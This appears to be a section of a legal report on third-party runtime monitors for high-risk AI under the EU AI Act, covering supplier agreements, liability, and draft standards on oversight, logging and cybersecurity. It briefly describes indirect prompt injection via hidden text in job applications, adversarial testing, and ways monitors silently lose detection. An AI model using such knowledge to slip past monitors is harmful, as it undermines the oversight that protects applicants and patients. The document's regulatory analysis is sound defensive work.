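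Small updates can also add up. If a vendor ships twelve monthly updates that each lower the detection rate by one percentage point, a rate of 90% falls to 78% in a year, and the monitor misses 44 of 200 harmful rankings instead of 20. Schnurr suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check on whether small updates have together become substantial, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden. Schnurr also thinks routine maintenance should generally stay outside the regime, since providers might otherwise delay improvements to avoid a new assessment. A provider would catch the decline without a new rule if it tested each update against the original version as well as the previous one.

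A change to the ranking tool can weaken the monitor too. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital links several AI systems, and the supplier of one recalibrates its risk score. The update follows a plan declared in advance and makes that system more accurate, but the systems that use the score may now receive values outside the range for which their makers validated them. Similarly, if a ranking tool starts to give higher scores overall, a monitor tuned to the old scores could become less reliable. In arrangement C, the provider would not know that it needed to warn anyone.

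An employer that becomes the provider must carry out a new conformity assessment, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. Under the Blue Guide, it does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it remains the provider of its other customers' copies. Since the Omnibus, Article 25(2) has specified that the original provider must help the new one where relevant, including with sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. An original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system", but that exception seems useless for a ranking tool that was high-risk from the start.

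Article 25(1) applies to any "other third-party" as well as to deployers. Read literally, it could make a vendor the provider if the vendor pushed an unplanned update to the tool that undermined the tool's compliance. No guidance yet addresses this case.

### When something goes wrong

After sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred, and then to investigate them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, not only physical injuries.

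Suppose that, in arrangement A, an update makes the built-in monitor block 30% of applications from people who write in a second language, up from 10%. An employer notices that its shortlists now include almost no one from some groups.

1. The employer suspends the tool and informs the provider or distributor and the authority. If it has identified a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules of Article 73 apply to the employer.
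2. The provider reports the incident, assesses the risk and takes corrective action, for example by going back to the previous version of the monitor.
3. To find the cause, the provider needs the vendor's logs and the test results for the update. Article 73 makes the provider cooperate with the authorities but, as Schnurr points out, creates no matching duty for others in the supply chain. The vendor has to help only so far as Article 25(4) and the agreement under it require.
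4. The vendor may already know of the same fault at other customers. The provider cannot ask about an incident that it has never heard of, so the agreement should oblige the vendor to report such faults unprompted.

The same fault is harder to trace in arrangement B, where the provider may have no contract with the vendor. In arrangement C, the provider may be able to show that its tool worked properly and that the employer's own filter caused the damage. Three companies then hold separate parts of the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties built on disclosure by providers do not adequately address this "many hands" problem for AI agents.

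Post-market monitoring could catch the fault earlier. In arrangement A, the monitor can send the provider weekly counts of blocks and alerts from every employer that agrees to share them, and the provider would easily notice a jump across many customers on the day of an update. When customers buy their own monitors, the provider receives such counts only if the customers choose to share them.

### What the supplier agreement must settle

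Article 25(4) does not list the terms of the agreement, beyond basing them on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Schnurr proposes categories of information for several of the Act's requirements, though not for human oversight. Applied to a monitor, they suggest five subjects:

- Error rates. The vendor should give detection and false-alarm rates, broken down by language and type of case, and explain how it measured them. It should also name conditions under which performance drops, and let the provider run its own tests.
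- Access to logs. Providers and deployers must keep logs only to the extent that these are under their control. If the monitor's log exists only in the vendor's cloud, neither of them may have to keep it, so the agreement should require the vendor to store it for at least six months and hand it over on request.
- Notice of changes. The vendor should announce new versions, changed default thresholds and a change of base model early enough for the provider to test them, keep the old version running meanwhile, and give long notice before it withdraws the product. Urgent security patches need a faster procedure.
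- Failure behaviour. The parties have to settle whether the system stops or continues when the monitor is down, how quickly the vendor raises the alarm, and who can switch to the fallback mode.
- Help with assessment. The vendor should supply documents for the conformity assessment, answer questions from authorities or a notified body, and name a contact for incidents.

Schnurr recommends combining "pull", where the provider requests information, with "push", where the vendor sends it unprompted, because the provider will not always know what to ask for. The provider can request information when it is investigating a particular ranking, but the vendor has to report updates and newly found weaknesses, since the provider may have no other way of learning about them.

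Some vendors will object that such details are trade secrets, or that attackers could exploit them. According to Schnurr, Recital 88 protects suppliers' intellectual property and trade secrets. The matching rule in Article 25(5), however, refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3, not to the supplier agreement in paragraph 4. Schnurr suggests sorting information by sensitivity. A vendor could publish the monitor's purpose and main functions, share test results under a confidentiality agreement, and show its most sensitive security findings to a trusted third party that confirms them to the provider. Schnurr also mentions sending information to the authorities instead of the provider, but concedes that Article 25(4) gives no separate legal basis for this.

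The duty has limits. In Schnurr's view, a vendor may refuse requests unrelated to a specific obligation of the provider, and the provider can ask for more the more a component shapes the system's risks. By that measure, a provider can ask much more about a monitor that decides which rankings a recruiter reads than about a filter that removes swear words from cover letters. If the vendor depends on another company's language model, Schnurr thinks the vendor should obtain the necessary information from that company and pass it on, because the provider of the ranking tool has no contract with that company. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, by academics and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, warns that gaps in what suppliers disclose may make it hard for employers to oversee the system in any meaningful way, which would harm applicants.

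Article 25(4) does not apply to those who make tools or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. A provider that downloads an open-source monitor therefore has no right to an agreement, error rates or notice of changes, and must do all the testing itself. But it can inspect the code and keep using the version it tested, and no vendor can switch the monitor off. The exception does not cover general-purpose AI models, so a guard built on a large language model might fall outside it, depending on how general its abilities still are. Under Recital 103, the exception would also not cover components that a company monetises, for instance by selling technical support.

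The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of what third parties may supply under Article 25(4), so the provision now clearly covers a vendor that supplies only a guard model. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that Parliament officials wanted to extend cooperation to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable.

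Companies drafting these agreements have had little official help. Article 25(4) allows but does not require the AI Office to recommend free, voluntary model terms, and in June 2026 Schnurr was still suggesting what such terms should contain. The Commission's list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, as well as a voluntary template for post-market monitoring. According to Schnurr, both sets of guidelines were still in preparation in June 2026. When the draft guidelines on classification came out in May, Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, expected guidance on compliance obligations to follow. A provider that signs a monitor contract before those guidelines are final would benefit from a clause that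 lets it reopen the terms.

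## Whether the monitor is itself regulated, and who is liable when it fails

A monitor vendor must help the provider under their supplier agreement, and it may have duties of its own, depending on how the monitor works, what the vendor sells it for and how customers receive it. If the monitor fails, the vendor may have to compensate the people harmed.

### Is the monitor an AI system?

The high-risk rules can apply to a monitor itself only if the monitor is an AI system. Under Article 3(1), as quoted in the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions.

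The Commission published separate guidelines on this definition in February 2025. According to the National Law Review, the guidelines exclude manually programmed scripts, ordinary database software and simple forecasts from historical averages. A blocklist or a rule that blocks any rejection lacking a recruiter's name is therefore probably not an AI system. A trained classifier probably is one, because it has learned from examples how to score text. A language model that judges cases against a written policy probably is one too.

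Some monitors are harder to classify under the Act's definition of an AI system. A fairness monitor that compares two selection rates with a fixed limit only does arithmetic, so it probably falls outside the definition. An anomaly detector that has learned normal readings from past data is probably covered. Recital 12 of the Act also includes logic-based software that infers from encoded knowledge, which might cover an elaborate policy engine. A product that combines a blocklist with a classifier is an AI system because of the classifier. The Commission's guidelines on the definition are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle such cases.

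Even a rule list that is not an AI system counts as part of any high-risk tool that contains it.

If the monitor is an AI system, the vendor is its provider, even when the monitor is not high-risk. In that case the vendor's duties are light, such as taking measures to support the AI literacy of its staff. However, the fines for breaching the duty to make a supplier agreement apply to "providers and operators", so they seem to apply to a vendor of an AI-based monitor but not to a vendor of a plain rule engine.

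### Can it be high-risk in its own right?

A monitor may sound like a safety component by nature, but the Act uses the term more narrowly. The definition in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, covers a component of a product or AI system in two cases:

- its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property;
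- people or property would be in danger if it failed or malfunctioned.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls this test narrower than the old one. The change may not help monitor vendors much. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which predate the final text, count supervising another safety system as a safety function. They also treat missed detections, false alarms and gradual drift as possible failures.

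A monitor that is a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that falls under Annex I and needs an outside assessment, or to critical infrastructure listed in Annex III, such as electricity supply.

A monitor has a safety function if it supervises, in real time, a grid component that disconnects a faulty line within 50 milliseconds. But only fixed rules are fast enough for that job, and a monitor made of fixed rules is probably not an AI system, so it cannot be high-risk. A slower monitor that uses a trained model could be high-risk.

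The European Commission's draft examples for electricity grids leave it unclear whether a monitor that alerts an operator is high-risk. One example classes as high-risk an AI system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown. Another exempts a system that detects anomalies and warns the control centre, because the operator decides and other safeguards exist. An alerting monitor could fit either example. A monitor that shuts down equipment itself, with no backup, is more clearly high-risk, while one used solely for cybersecurity is not high-risk.

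The draft also limits this category to operators that a member state has designated as critical. A vendor may not know which of its customers have been designated, since the designation can be confidential. The Commission points out that these customers can demand compliance in their contracts without revealing their designation.

The Commission's draft treats an AI vision system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near as a safety component. On the same reasoning, an AI monitor that supervises that system is also a safety component, even if the vendor supplies it as an add-on or a remote service. But because the Omnibus moved machinery within Annex I, the vendor's requirements come from the Machinery Regulation, even if the monitor is high-risk. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, legislators made the move because applying the Machinery Regulation and the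 AI Act together might lead to overlaps.

For the recruitment tool, the question is whether the monitor itself analyses applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission reads "evaluate" broadly enough to cover a system that appreciably influences the decision, for example by prioritising some applicants. The concept of a safety component does not settle this, because Annex III lists recruitment as a use in its own right and, for critical infrastructure, the draft excludes components that only prevent non-physical harm, such as a breach of rights.

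A monitor that estimates whether an applicant deserved a higher score evaluates that applicant. If an employer buys it separately for that purpose, it is probably high-risk, and it is unlikely to qualify for the exemptions because it profiles people. A filter that only removes hidden text does not evaluate applicants. However, the Act takes a system's intended purpose partly from sales material, so a vendor that promotes a general text filter as a way to find underrated candidates has described a recruitment use.

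If the provider builds the monitor into the ranking tool, the draft treats the two as one high-risk system, and the tool's provider is responsible for it. The draft exempts AI systems that audit past hiring decisions using anonymised data, but that exemption is of little use to a runtime monitor, which works on live job applications.

If a monitor is itself high-risk, its vendor has all the duties of a provider, from risk management to the CE marking. But under Article 25(3), the manufacturer of a medical device such as the infusion pump becomes the provider if it sells the monitor with the device under its own name.

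If the monitor is itself a high-risk AI system, Article 14 would apply to it too. A vendor selling it as a substitute for human oversight would have to design it so that people can oversee it.

### Security duties and personal data

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software that a company sells in the EU, whether or not it uses AI. A monitor that customers install on their own servers is a "product with digital elements", and the vendor is its manufacturer. The duties start on two dates:

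- Since 11 September 2026, the vendor has had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. It must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists these reporting duties among the main changes of the third quarter. They also cover monitors sold earlier.
- From 11 December 2027, a newly marketed monitor must meet the act's security requirements and carry the CE marking. The vendor must assess its cybersecurity risks, document its components, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

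Breaches of the Cyber Resilience Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The first standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November 2026 and sets general principles for a product's whole life, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More than 30 others are in preparation.

Whether the act covers a hosted monitor depends on what the customer receives, so two vendors with the same classifier can have different duties. If the vendor supplies a gateway program that sends each text to the vendor's cloud for checking, the act covers both parts, because the program can't work without the cloud. The Commission gives the similar example of a cloud service for managing a smart lock remotely. If the vendor supplies no software and customers send texts to its online service, the monitor is probably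 outside the act, though larger cloud companies may have security duties under another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive.

A vendor that reads job applications or patients' readings usually acts as a "processor" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), meaning it handles personal data on behalf of the employer or hospital, the "controller". It needs a written contract and may use the data only as the controller instructs. If it trains its next classifier on the applications for its own benefit, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis, which is harder to find for health data. For fairness monitoring, the Omnibus lets employers process data on ethnic origin to detect bias, but only if "other parties" do not receive or access it (European Parliament and Council). The vendor could argue that it is not another party because the GDPR's definition of a "third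 party" excludes processors, but the Omnibus uses a different term. Until this is settled, it is safer to run the monitor on the employer's own systems without giving the vendor access.

### Liability for defective products

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. It expressly covers AI and other software, and the legal blog Inside Privacy expects it to lead to more claims. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it treats software as a product however the customer receives it, so it covers hosted monitors.

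Suppose a vendor supplies the AI monitor in the infusion pump. The monitor misses a dangerous dose, and the patient suffers €300,000 in harm. If the monitor is defective, so is the pump, and the patient can claim from both the pump's manufacturer and the vendor whose component caused the defect. The two are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the full €300,000 from either. Whoever pays can then seek a contribution from the other.

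If the hospital added the monitor without the pump manufacturer's consent, the manufacturer is liable only for defects in its own pump. The vendor remains liable for the monitor as a separate product.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to prevent it. This is a problem for monitor vendors because every monitor misses some cases. A vendor could argue that nobody was entitled to expect perfection from a monitor with a published detection rate of 90%. That defence is weaker if the vendor advertised complete protection.

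The vendor is not liable if the defect came from the pump's design or from the pump manufacturer's instructions to the vendor. If the vendor's own update later broke the monitor, the vendor usually can't avoid liability by arguing that the monitor was sound when sold. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small software businesses in Austria, Januschewsky (2026) warns that manufacturers can be liable for both faulty updates and missing security updates while they control the software.

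No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the patient, but the companies can divide the cost between themselves. For example, a pump manufacturer may agree not to seek a contribution from a vendor that is a small or micro enterprise. If the patient then sued the manufacturer, the manufacturer would bear the whole €300,000.

Patients would find it hard to prove a fault in a classifier. The directive therefore gives them access to evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise (Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*). Courts can presume this when, for example, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

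### How many countries are ready

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction moved this date forward by one day. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial later modification can bring them under the new ones.

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are behind. As of about mid-August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken first steps. It reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

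Germany's parliament has since adopted its law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that the German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December and let consumers claim for lost data. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

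The delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. In a country without a new law, the injured patient would have to rely on the old national rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

National laws will also differ on some points. According to Reed Smith, compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, and the Finnish and Swedish drafts make the presumptions easier to trigger. Finland will also keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product. A vendor of a new kind of AI monitor might otherwise rely on that defence.

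### An update that stops flagging a group of cases

Suppose it is 2028 and the provider of the ranking tool has built in a hosted AI monitor. Across all employers, the tool ranks 60 applicants with foreign professional licences too low each month, and the monitor flags 54 of them for recruiters to correct. The monitor's vendor then installs an update without telling anyone, and the monitor stops flagging this group. The number of alerts falls slightly, which looks like an improvement. By the time somebody notices three months later, employers have rejected 162 wrongly ranked applicants whom the old version of the monitor would have flagged.

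The tool's provider is responsible for the whole system, so the market surveillance authority can demand documents from it, order it to correct or withdraw the tool, and fine it. The authority can also act against an employer that ignored the instructions or had no competent overseer. An employer that followed all the instructions and had no reason to suspect a fault has probably not breached the Act. If the provider also developed the general-purpose model behind the tool, the AI Office acts instead of the national authority.

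The authority has the least power over the vendor, even though the vendor made the mistake. Article 79 lets authorities investigate any AI system that presents a risk, including a risk to fundamental rights. But if the built-in monitor is not itself high-risk, the vendor had few requirements to breach. The secret update may breach the vendor's contract with the provider, but it is up to the provider to enforce that contract.

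The data protection authority could examine whether employers rejected applicants by automated decision without a recruiter's real involvement. It could pursue the vendor only if the vendor broke its own duties, for instance by misusing the applications. The Cyber Resilience Act hardly helps, because a drop in detection is not a cybersecurity incident unless it involves an attacker or a security weakness.

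The rejected applicants will usually get nothing under the Product Liability Directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A lost chance of a job is a purely financial loss, and under Recital 24 neither such losses nor discrimination can trigger liability on their own. An applicant who became clinically depressed could try to claim for the illness and its costs, but would have to show that the monitor was defective and caused the illness.

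The most promising claim is against the employer, under the national laws that implement EU equality directives. The European Commission notes that these rules already protect job seekers. Ranking foreign licences too low may put people of certain ethnic origins at a disadvantage, which can be indirect discrimination even if nobody intended it. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. In *Draehmpaehl*, a 1997 sex discrimination case, the Court of Justice held that compensation may not depend on the employer's fault. It also allowed a cap of three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination.

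Applicants outside a protected group have fewer options. If the update had stopped flagging people with two-column résumés, they would have lost the same opportunities but could hardly have claimed discrimination. They could seek compensation under the GDPR if the employer had broken its rules on automated decisions. The AI Act lets them complain to the authority and ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, but gives them no right to compensation. The Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025. A direct claim against the vendor would depend on national law, and many countries restrict claims for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract.

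The cost can still reach the vendor through contracts. Suppose an error in the vendor's software leads employers to pay 30 applicants €6,000 each, or €180,000, which they recover from the tool's provider. The provider then claims the money from the vendor, whose terms limit its liability to a year's fees, here €40,000. The directive's ban on such limits does not help the provider, because it protects only injured people. The provider therefore bears the other €140,000, unless it negotiated a higher limit or national law sets this one aside.

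## What the European standards say

The Act leaves practical details open, such as how quickly an overseer must be able to react and how a provider should test for automation bias. Technical standards could supply them. The first standard to gain legal effect under the Act, in October 2026, covers quality management. The standard on human oversight is still a draft.

### How a standard gains legal effect

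A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body develops at the Commission's request. It acquires legal effect in five steps:

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request. It sent the first one on AI in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*.
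2. A committee writes a draft, which carries the prefix "prEN". For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), whose experts work in several groups.
3. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain, open the draft to public enquiry and collect comments.
4. The national bodies vote on the revised text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it with the prefix "EN".
5. The Commission reviews the standard and, if it is satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

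From then on, authorities must presume that a high-risk system following the standard meets the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). An authority can rebut this presumption of conformity by showing that the system falls short. Using a standard is voluntary, so a provider may prove compliance in another way.

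The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that each cited standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. If a requirement is missing from the annex, the presumption of conformity does not cover it, even if the standard discusses it at length. The presumption applies to the high-risk system, so a vendor cannot obtain it for an ordinary monitor, though the monitor may help the provider's system follow the standard.

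The quality management standard, EN 18286, took about a year to go from public enquiry to citation by the Commission. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to enquiry in October 2025, and the final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The human oversight draft went to enquiry in late July 2026. At the same pace, the Commission would cite it in mid-2027, about four months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

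### What the Commission asked for

The Commission's request lists human oversight separately from accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The 2023 version asked for standards covering both kinds of measure in Article 14(3), those the provider builds in and those it identifies for the deployer to implement. The measures had to let users understand, monitor, interpret, assess and influence the system's operation. For remote biometric identification, the Commission also wanted measures to support confirmation by two people. It described what people should be able to do and left the choice of technology to the standards bodies.

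That request predates the final Act. The Commission replaced it in 2025 with a new one, numbered C(2025) 3871 according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). A paper from the Council of the EU gives April 2025 as the first deadline for adopting the standards and August 2026 as the second. EN 18286 met the second deadline, but the draft on human oversight was still open for comment in October 2026.

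JTC 21 has also rearranged the series that draft belongs to, which makes older guides unreliable. In October 2025, Part 1 of the "AI trustworthiness framework" covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. In March 2026, Serbia's standards institute registered Part 3 as a standard on both transparency and human oversight (ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026)). By that summer, Part 1 covered only logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), published in February by a German engineering association, places human oversight in Part 1, which is now the logging standard.

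### The draft on human oversight

The draft, prEN 18229-3, runs to about 29 pages. DIN sells it from €105.20, but the contents list is free (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). The headings show which subjects the draft covers, so they can indicate where a monitor might fit, but they do not include the requirements needed to judge whether it would meet the standard.

The draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. In the recruitment example, this is the provider of the ranking tool. The draft's term for the overseer is "designated person".

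**Three categories of measure.** Clause 5.3 divides oversight measures into three categories, and a third-party monitor could contribute to each:

- Retrospective review measures. A monitor that records its findings could supply the log, and a fairness monitor could supply the statistics for people to examine.
- Alert-triggered intervention measures. An alerting monitor that passes unusual rankings to a recruiter fits here most naturally.
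- Continuous monitoring measures. A monitor could provide a live display of error rates or drift for someone to watch.

None of the three names describes software that blocks cases by itself. Software that silently blocks cases might still fall under risk management or cybersecurity, but a vendor would struggle to present it as any of the three.

The first category is also relevant to the dispute over how closely a person must be involved. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, does not particularly recommend review after the event for high-risk uses. Judging by the heading, JTC 21 seems to accept such review in at least some cases, but the clause may limit it, for example to cases where people can undo the effects.

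**Time and workload.** Clause 5.2 connects oversight with risk management and has a subclause on "reaction timeframe". Suppose the ranking tool sends each rejection after an hour unless a recruiter objects. If alerts wait 50 minutes in a queue and each review takes five minutes, the recruiter has five minutes to spare. A provider that has to set or justify a reaction time would need to know how long the monitor takes and how many alerts it produces. The vendor holds part of that information.

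Monitor vendors will probably be most interested in subclause 5.2.4, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". It could apply to the grid component that must act within 50 milliseconds. The clause might allow an automatic monitor to act under certain conditions, require other safeguards, or require the provider to explain why a person cannot intervene. The heading fits all three readings, so a vendor cannot cite it as proof that software may replace the overseer.

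The next subclause concerns "overload and conflict". The job platform whose monitor produces 585 alerts a day has an overload problem, and a provider could hardly assess that overload without knowing the monitor's false-alarm rate. Another subclause covers reviewing who is assigned which oversight tasks, which matters when an employer shares oversight with a vendor's review desk.

Clause 5.4 deals with measures that the deployer implements, so it corresponds to arrangement B, in which the provider's instructions require the employer to install a monitor. Its subclauses cover the conditions for such measures, their documentation, "limitations on residual risk" and notifications.

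The subclause on residual risk could restrict how much risk control a provider may leave to its customers. Suppose the tool produces 200 harmful rankings in 10,000 and the provider relies on each employer's monitor to catch 180 of them. A strict limit might rule this out, because the tool would be unsafe wherever an employer failed to install the monitor. No heading mentions monitors that employers add on their own initiative, and Article 14(3) does not cover them either.

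Clause 5.5 has separate subclauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Laux and Ruschemeier feared that providers would reduce the awareness duty to a warning notice, but the testing subclause suggests that JTC 21 wants more than that. The next clause starts on the same page as clause 5.5, which leaves little room for a detailed test method, so a provider would probably still have to design its own experiment.

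**The power to intervene.** Clause 5.7 covers what the designated person must be able to do, with subclauses called "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". In the ranking tool, these could mean:

- setting a score aside and judging the application without it;
- replacing the tool's ranking with the recruiter's own;
- restoring an applicant whom the tool has already rejected;
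- switching to a mode in which the tool passes on applications unranked.

A monitor could provide the controls for all four. But if the monitor blocks applications, the recruiter would need the same powers over those blocks. Article 14(4)(d) also mentions deciding not to use the system at all, which has no heading of its own.

For remote biometric identification, clause 5.8 covers "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" and the independence of the human reviewers. A simple software gate could enforce human oversight, without replacing the reviewers, by holding every match until two people have separately confirmed it.

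The draft has an Annex ZA, but the contents list does not show which paragraphs of Article 14 the annex covers. Even after the standard is cited, a provider would therefore have to check the table in that annex before relying on the standard for, say, the overseer's ability to interpret outputs.

ISO/IEC DIS 42105 is a separate, international draft on the same subject (DIN's *Information technology* (2025)). It offers guidance, and DIN lists it without a European number, so following it would not create a presumption of conformity.

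### Risk management

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). In the robustness example, one monitor left between 20 and 100 harmful rankings in 10,000, depending on whether it shared blind spots with the tool. The provider would have to set its own limit on harmful rankings, justify it and test against it.

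Clause 9 includes a "hierarchy of risk control", followed by subclauses on verifying risk controls and evaluating the remaining risk. Article 9 of the Act already sets such a hierarchy, so under the standard a provider would probably also need to justify buying a monitor instead of repairing the broken résumé converter.

The draft also defines the "state of the art" as what people in the field currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not include experimental research. Under this definition, a provider would not have to buy every new kind of monitor. But once using a type of monitor has become normal practice, a provider would find it harder to explain why it doesn't have one.

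### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, gives monitors the clearest role. It supports Article 15(5) and has headings on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five problems listed there (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)). Under its definition, detection relies on monitoring, analysis of the system's behaviour or deviations from expected operation, and can take place while the system runs. A runtime monitor that detects problems this way fits the definition.

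The draft's definition of "indirect prompt injection" covers instructions that an attacker embeds in data an AI system later processes. This includes the applicant who hides instructions in white text, since the recruiter using the tool never typed them. The draft also has sections on adversarial testing, how much testers should assume an attacker knows, and which points in the life cycle trigger tests. A provider could use these sections to plan its tests of a monitor, for example by telling only some testers how the monitor works.

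According to its introduction, the draft cybersecurity standard "does not replace non-cybersecurity requirements", and it gives human oversight as an example of these. The draft's use of the word "control" might mislead, because it covers measures that limit the consequences of an attack, whether or not a person is involved. A vendor could therefore supply such a measure without giving anyone control over the system.

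The draft also accepts that no measure stops every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify it in the technical documentation. A monitor bought from a third party could therefore serve as an alternative measure, provided there is evidence that it works.

### Logging

The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, has headings on events that help people analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that help the deployer monitor the system (CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). A monitor's alerts, blocks and version changes could fall under these headings. The draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for specifications on how AI systems log events.

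Only the part on remote biometric identification has a heading on the people involved in a review, so it is unclear whether a ranking tool's log would have to show which recruiter was on duty and what that person could do. Given Janssen's argument about what logs can prove, a provider might want to record this even if the final standard does not require it.

### Accuracy and robustness

Providers would most need help with monitors on robustness, since it includes errors that a tool and its monitor share. The draft on accuracy and robustness was numbered prEN 18229-2 in October 2025, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists that number under transparency. The robustness draft's new number and stage are unclear, so providers can't yet plan combined tests of a tool and its monitor around it.

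Other drafts touch on the subject. One covers bias in AI systems (prEN 18283), which matters for fairness monitors, and another covers dataset quality (prEN 18284). Two more describe how to evaluate the accuracy of language systems (prEN ISO/IEC 23282) and computer vision systems (prEN 18281).

### Quality management and bought-in monitors

The October 2025 enquiry draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is the most specific about outside suppliers, although the published version may differ in detail. For a monitor, the draft would oblige the provider to:

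- set criteria for choosing the vendor, including its reliability and the monitor's likely effect on the AI system;
- check that the monitor meets the provider's requirements, and keep records of the checks;
- monitor the vendor's performance and re-evaluate it;
- keep the monitor within the control of the provider's own quality management system.

The draft also recommends that the provider tell the vendor about its acceptance procedures, and that the two agree on how the vendor will disclose future vulnerabilities.

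The standard's clause on changes could help limit the combined effect of small updates. A provider that plans changes in advance can document numerical limits for test results and the cumulative effect of the planned changes. If a monitor starts with a detection rate of 90%, the lower limit is 88%, and each update lowers the rate by one percentage point, the third update would fail because it takes the rate below the limit.

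Another clause resembles arrangement B. If the provider cannot monitor a system without the deployer's help, it must include monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where this is necessary to reduce risk. It must then consider recommending tools that are not integrated into the system, which could include a third-party monitor. However, the clause concerns the provider's monitoring of its product after sale, so following it does not show that anyone oversees individual rankings.

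These passages cover outside components and tools in general. No heading in the drafts on human oversight, risk management, cybersecurity, logging or quality management mentions guardrails or third-party runtime monitors. Unless the final texts add specific rules for them, a provider will have to combine the general rules on suppliers with the rules on oversight and robustness.

Annex ZA of the enquiry draft covers the first sentence of Article 11(1), most of Article 17 and Article 72, but not Articles 14 or 15. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* likewise links the published standard mainly to Article 17 and describes it as part of a wider set. A provider with an excellent procedure for choosing monitors would therefore still have to prove that its tool is robust and that people can oversee it.

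Even for quality management, the presumption has gaps. Article 17 requires the quality system to include risk management, but the draft's annex covers this point only if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9, and the standard for that is still a draft. Article 40(1), as Springlex reproduces it, refers to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, while Article 17 is in Section 3. Read literally, Article 40(1) would not support a presumption for quality management, although the annex assumes one.

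### Where each document stands

The table gives the latest known stage of each document as of December 2026.

| Document | Subject | Main link to the Act | Stage | Enquiry result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Articles 17 and 72 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 | Approved and published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | Not known |
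| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Article 12 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | Not known |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Article 13 | Draft, stage unclear | Not known |
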